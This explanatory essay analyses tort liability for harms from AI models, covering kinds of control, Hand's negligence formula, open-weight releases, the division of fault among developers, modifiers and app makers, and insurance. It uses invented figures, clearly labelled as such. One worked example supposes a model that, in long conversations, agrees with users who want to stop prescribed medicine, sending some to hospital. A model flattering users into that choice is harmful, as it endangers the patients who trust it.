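| FoloToy and OpenAI, Kumma | OpenAI had warned publicly that safeguards can weaken in long conversations | FoloToy: tested the bear before selling it. OpenAI: asked what the product was before supplying it | No lawsuit; OpenAI enforced its usage policy |
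| xAI, Grok images | It reported one request as abuse | Blocked the requests and closed the account while the abuse continued | The plaintiffs: a design that permits sexual images |
| Stability AI, Tennessee images | By late 2022, that filtering training data could limit such images | Filtered the data before each release | The plaintiffs: weaker safeguards in later versions |
| Meta, *Bouck* | Meta said it didn't know what the adverts contained | Reviewed the adverts before running them | The judge: Meta's tools helped write the adverts; later, a securities statute |
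| Any manufacturer, EU directive | Usually irrelevant | Prevented defects until its control ended | A defect, and whether it arose before control ended |

Most of the companies running hosted models face claims about what they did while the harm was happening, but the claims against Stability AI are about decisions it made years earlier. What a company knew matters in most of the examples, though Air Canada lost without anyone showing that it knew about the wrong answer.

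Most cases in the table involve hosted models, although people download open models millions of times a month. One likely reason is that someone harmed by a hosted model can usually find out which company to sue, so the imbalance doesn't show that hosted models do more harm.

### Four kinds of control

The idea that responsibility should follow control is incomplete, because "control" can mean at least four things:

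- control over design, which is the power to decide what a model or product is like, including its training data, its refusals and an app's personality;
- control over access, which is the power to decide who can have it, for example by checking ages or closing accounts;
- control over use, which is the power to see and limit what people do with it as they do it;
- control over correction, which is the power to repair or withdraw it after release.

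A company can have some of these kinds of control without the others. Stability AI had full control over the design of Stable Diffusion, but gave up almost all of the other three kinds when it published the weights. OpenAI could cut off FoloToy's access to GPT-4o but couldn't control who bought the bear. Buytaert points out on dri.es that a site that stores other people's models can decide what to display about a model's origin, which security checks to run on the files and who can download them. The site can't, however, change how a model behaves.

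The legal claims also concern different kinds of control. A design-defect claim is about design, negligent entrustment is about access, and a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* is about use. The EU's rule on later defects is mostly about correction. So a developer that can no longer correct its model may still be liable for how it designed the model or to whom it gave the model.

Buytaert compares this to drink-driving. American states license bars and set alcohol limits for drivers. In many states, a bar can also be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone, even though it decided only whether to serve the drink and had no control over the car.

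### When a precaution is worth its cost

A company that could have prevented harm was not necessarily careless in failing to do so. American lawyers often approach the question of carelessness through a case about a barge.

On 4 January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in Manhattan after two men from a tug had failed to secure it properly. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had gone ashore the previous evening, so nobody knew it was leaking and it sank. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the man's absence made the barge's owner partly to blame.

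Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if B is less than P × L. The harbour was crowded, the January days were short and crews were constantly moving barges, so Hand thought it fair to require someone on board during working hours.

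Suppose a chatbot without a certain filter has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million injury. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. If the filter would remove the danger, a developer would be careless to omit it at a cost of $50,000 a year, but not at $500,000. Few precautions remove a danger completely, so it is more accurate to compare a precaution's cost with the reduction in expected harm.

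The burden includes more than money. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. A developer could cheaply train its model to refuse them all, which might prevent some self-harm, but many other people would lose information they need.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, for instance, jurors simply consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Nobody has reliable figures for how often a new model will cause a particular injury. The formula is most useful for identifying what the two sides disagree about, such as whether a danger was unlikely or a safeguard too expensive.

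### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Hand's formula is used to test one party's precautions at a time. When several companies could have prevented the same harm, economists and lawyers often look for the cheapest cost avoider, meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. The law professor Guido Calabresi developed this idea. In a 1972 article, he and Hirschoff proposed assigning the loss to whichever party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and act on the result. A court would not have to make that comparison itself.

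*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from LawAI, applies the idea to the whole chain of companies behind an AI system. It suggests that developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as invented facts, while the law might concentrate on the user in cases of deliberate misuse. But it also gives an example with no obvious answer, in which someone relies on false medical information from a model. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it.

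The suggestion about deliberate misuse is incomplete because the threat of paying damages does little to deter someone who is anonymous or has no money. A criminal is always the cheapest cost avoider in a narrow sense, since he can simply not commit the crime, but a developer may be the cheapest cost avoider among the parties that the law can influence.

Sometimes the victim could have avoided the harm most easily. A reader commenting on *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks this is usually true because victims are closest to the harm. Jake Moffatt, for example, could have clicked a link and found Air Canada's real refund policy within a minute. But the effort of a precaution has to be counted across everyone who would need to take it. Every customer would have had to check the policy, while the airline could correct the wrong answer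 once for all of them. The Tennessee teenagers had no realistic precaution, since they would have had to avoid being photographed at a school dance.

### One harm, three ways to deploy the model

Suppose that in long conversations a model tends to agree with people who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine. Without precautions, 40 users a year end up in hospital as a result. Each injury costs $500,000, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. All the numbers in this example are invented.

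The model could reach the same number of people in three ways. The developer could offer it as a general chatbot on its own website. Another company could use it, through an API, in an app that reminds patients to take their medicine. Or the developer could publish the weights, which people would run on their own computers through 200 small programs made by different volunteers. The table gives the yearly cost of each precaution and the harm it would prevent if it were the only precaution taken.

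| Precaution | Developer's own chatbot | Medicine app on a hosted model | Open weights in 200 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer monitors conversations | Costs $2m, prevents $14m | Costs $3m, prevents $6m | Impossible |
| App makers design around the danger | Costs $6m, prevents $10m | Costs $1m, prevents $14m | Costs $20m, prevents $14m |
| Developer tests and retrains the model before release | Costs $3m, prevents $8m | Costs $3m, prevents $8m | Costs $3m, prevents $6m |

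For the developer's own chatbot, monitoring is the best precaution. The developer can see the whole conversation and step in when someone talks about stopping a medicine. Redesigning the chatbot, perhaps by limiting long conversations, is more disruptive because it annoys millions of people who never mention medicine.

In the medicine app, the app company's design prevents the most harm. The company knows what each patient takes and can pass a worrying conversation to a pharmacist. The model developer sees the requests but not the patient's records, so its monitoring prevents less harm. Stopping a medicine is sometimes the right decision, and the app company can better tell when it isn't. *Mapping AI Policy* similarly favours measures close to the user when harm depends on context, and measures further up the chain when something is harmful in any context.

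With open weights, the developer can't monitor users. Redesigning 200 programs at $100,000 each would cost more than the harm it would prevent. The developer can therefore only test and retrain the model before release, although some users will undo the retraining.

Several other precautions in the table look worthwhile only if nobody has already taken the best one. Monitoring the developer's own chatbot leaves $6 million of harm. If testing prevents 40% of the remaining harm, it would save another $2.4 million but cost $3 million, so the developer could reasonably skip it. If testing cost only $2 million, the developer should both monitor and test.

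The type of harm also matters. If a model could help someone kill thousands of people before anyone noticed, monitoring might come too late even in a hosted service, and testing before release would become much more important.

### Escaping a duty by giving up control

The same figures show the flaw in a duty that ends when control ends. The developer's own chatbot, with monitoring, costs society $8 million a year: $2 million for monitoring and $6 million for the remaining injuries. Open weights with testing cost $17 million a year: $3 million for testing and $14 million for injuries. Publishing the weights is therefore $9 million a year worse, before counting any benefits of openness.

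If the developer's duties ended when its control did, it would have to pay for monitoring while it hosted the model but would have no duties after publishing the weights. It would therefore have no legal reason to test the model before publishing it. Publishing the model untested would save the developer $2 million a year, while the harm to users would rise from $6 million to $20 million.

The best reply is that publishing the weights is a choice, and the developer should make it with reasonable care. It could have kept the model on its own servers as a precaution, and it chose not to. In this example, publishing is reasonable if openness brings benefits worth more than $9 million a year, such as outside research, or privacy for people who would rather not discuss their health on a company's servers. Publishing may even be the more careful choice. Ramakrishnan argues that once models with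 strong hacking abilities are common, publishing another could help defenders more than attackers.

Ramakrishnan also cites a precedent for holding people responsible for harm done after they have lost control. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case about a man killed by anthrax sent through the post, Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft and criminal misuse. Whoever held the anthrax would have lost control of it before the killer used it. Anthrax has far fewer ordinary uses than a language model, so the case supports a duty to take care before releasing a model much better than it supports a duty never to release one.

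Even with such a duty, a developer that publishes its weights can be harder to sue because it has no logs of how people use them. Ramakrishnan observes that this rewards the riskier form of release, but thinks negligence law partly corrects the incentive because a jury can count an unjustified release against the developer. That correction helps only victims who can identify the developer, which the Tennessee plaintiffs have found difficult.

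Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that under tort law the companies that build and deploy most eagerly may be those that underestimate their own risks. Open weights make this worse because one overconfident developer can make a dangerous model available to everyone. A duty of care gives that developer little reason to hesitate if it believes its model is safe, so some tests may need to be compulsory.

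### Escaping a duty by not looking

A developer can also keep control but avoid learning anything that might create a duty, for instance by turning off its classifiers or skipping a test.

Hand's formula deals with this tactic fairly well, because monitoring is itself a precaution. If monitoring costs $2 million and prevents $14 million of harm, a reasonable developer monitors, whether or not it already knows of a patient in danger. The barge's owner couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody had been on board to notice the leak.

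The victim would still have to prove that testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard when the developer never ran the test. Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum dose of a drug. Calabresi, by then a federal judge, wrote that if an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and one happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. A developer that skipped a standard test for how its model treats patients might therefore not benefit from the lack of results.

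Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, and treat doing so as evidence of reasonable care. This would reduce the legal danger of finding a problem. Courts would still need to tell serious investigations from superficial ones, and a company that found a serious problem and ignored it should not be able to use its records as evidence of reasonable care.

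### The cost to open research and small developers

A December 2023 policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, warned that liability for downstream harm would probably hurt developers of open models disproportionately. Many of these developers earn no money from their models to pay for lawyers.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects that courts and legislators have very different ideas of reasonable care, and that the emerging customs come mainly from companies with closed models. If a court treated constant monitoring as the industry standard, no developer of open weights could meet it. The article also points out that under exemptions for cheap or small models, a developer that crosses the threshold suddenly faces uncertain liability.

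Hand's formula reduces this burden because the duty shrinks with the expected harm. Suppose a university publishes a model with the same flaw but only 1% as many users. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, and a test that prevents 30% of that harm saves $60,000. The university could reasonably refuse to spend $3 million on testing, but it should run a $50,000 test if one exists. Hosting the model might also be unreasonably expensive for a university, whereas a company that already runs a large chatbot could do it for little extra.

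A small laboratory still can't be sure how popular its model will become, but a court should judge the decision by what the laboratory could have expected when it published. Small developers would also still have to pay to defend lawsuits under the formula, so they would benefit from clear rules about which tests are enough for which models.

### Dividing responsibility between several companies

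These rules allow a court to hold more than one party liable. In the barge case, Hand considered the collision damage and the sinking damage separately. A man on board couldn't have stopped the barge from drifting into the tanker, so the barge's owner could recover all of the collision damage from the tug's owner and the company that had chartered the tug. But he could have called for help before the barge sank, so each of the three companies had to bear a third of that loss.

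The same reasoning could apply to AI. A developer whose only fault was poor monitoring should pay for the harm that good monitoring would have prevented, but not for harm that happened before there was anything to notice.

American courts now usually divide fault by percentage. Suppose someone fine-tunes an open model and posts the altered version online. A company uses that version in a medicine app, and a patient is badly injured. A jury awards $1 million and assigns 20% of the fault to the original developer, 30% to the modifier and 50% to the app company.

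Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer owes $200,000 whether or not the others pay. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from any of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call contribution.

If everyone can pay, the two rules have the same final result. They differ when the app company is bankrupt or nobody can find the modifier. In the table, the remaining defendants must divide a missing share in proportion to their own fault, as some states require.

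| Who can pay | Patient receives, several liability | Patient receives, joint and several liability | Developer finally pays, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer and modifier | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Developer and app company | $700,000 | $1,000,000 | $286,000 |
| Developer only | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

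In the last row, several liability leaves an injured patient with a fifth of the award, while joint and several liability makes a developer that was one-fifth at fault pay all of it. Neither result is attractive, but the patient is usually less able to bear the loss and, unlike the developer, did nothing careless.

Several liability also gives defendants a reason to blame people who aren't in court. Some states let a jury assign fault to someone nobody has identified. With open weights, defendants may often be able to blame an anonymous person who modified the model, and every percentage point of fault the jury assigns to that person reduces what the patient receives.

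States have adopted various compromises. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the patient's $1 million consisted of $400,000 in economic losses and $600,000 for pain and suffering, and only the developer could pay, it would owe the full $400,000 plus 20% of the $600,000, or $520,000 in total. Texas generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears more than half of the fault, so this developer would owe $200,000 there.

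*Mapping AI Policy* suggests that joint and several liability may be appropriate for every company in the chain when something is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child abuse images. Each company would then have a reason to prevent the harm, including by avoiding customers who couldn't pay their share. The argument for making a distant developer pay an app company's share is weaker when the harm depends on how that app treats its users.

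Insolvency is a real possibility. Bot Mutiny reports that Character Technologies listed more than 200 creditors when it filed for bankruptcy. The right to contribution may also be worth little. Even in the barge case, the tug's owner could limit its liability to a fixed fund, and Hand noted that the company that chartered the tug might not recover its full contribution if the fund was too small.

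### What insurance could change

If the app company in this example had carried enough liability insurance, and the policy covered harm from AI, the insurer could have paid the company's $500,000 share after the bankruptcy. Insurance wouldn't help with an anonymous modifier, who is unlikely to have any.

Insurance could also affect how carefully a company behaves before anyone is hurt. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, which differ in cost and in how likely a disaster remains. If it must pay for a disaster regardless of fault, it can still lose at most $5 billion, so its expected cost is the cost of the programme plus the chance of disaster times $5 billion.

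Now suppose the law also makes it buy $50 billion of insurance, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The last column of the table adds that premium.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's total cost, uninsured | Developer's total cost, insured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $560m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $325m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $255m |

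The basic programme is cheapest for the developer without insurance, but insurance makes the comprehensive one cheapest because a lower chance of disaster brings a much lower premium. Hand's formula also requires the comprehensive programme, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced programme and reduces the expected harm by $800 million (0.4% of $200 billion).

Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence gives a developer better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt it, because a careful developer would owe nothing. The example only partly supports this. If reasonable care meant the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, because its $50 million cost is less than the basic programme's expected cost of $60 million. If reasonable care meant the comprehensive programme, a purely selfish developer would rather choose the basic programme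 and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million, than spend $200 million to avoid liability.

The insured version assumes that an insurer can measure the risk and check that the developer is running the programme. Van der Merwe and colleagues think premiums could influence companies more reliably than the distant prospect of a lawsuit, and they mention a proposal for compulsory insurance against catastrophic harm from publishing weights. But they note that insurers normally limit payouts, that some researchers think insurers' ability to supervise their customers is overstated, and that nobody may be able to price an unprecedented catastrophe.

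Ball suggests in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that a collective scheme like the one for nuclear power may eventually be necessary for the worst disasters. For ordinary business uses, he imagines AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each customer. A developer might cover most of a florist's losses but much less of a hospital's, and the contract could include compensation for outsiders. In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims. But an injured outsider has no part in the negotiation, so both companies have a reason to keep that compensation low unless the law sets a minimum.

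A compensation fund could help victims who can't find a solvent defendant. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* outlines a federal scheme for physical harm from AI, modelled on workers' compensation, which pays fixed benefits to people injured at work without making them prove fault. An agency would decide claims, and victims would lose the right to sue under state law for harms the scheme covered.

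If developers and app companies paid into such a fund, a patient could receive money without waiting for anyone to find the modifier. The payment might be much smaller than a jury's award, and the patient would probably still have to show that an AI system had caused the injury. Contributions would also have to reflect how safe each company's products were, or careful companies would subsidize careless ones.
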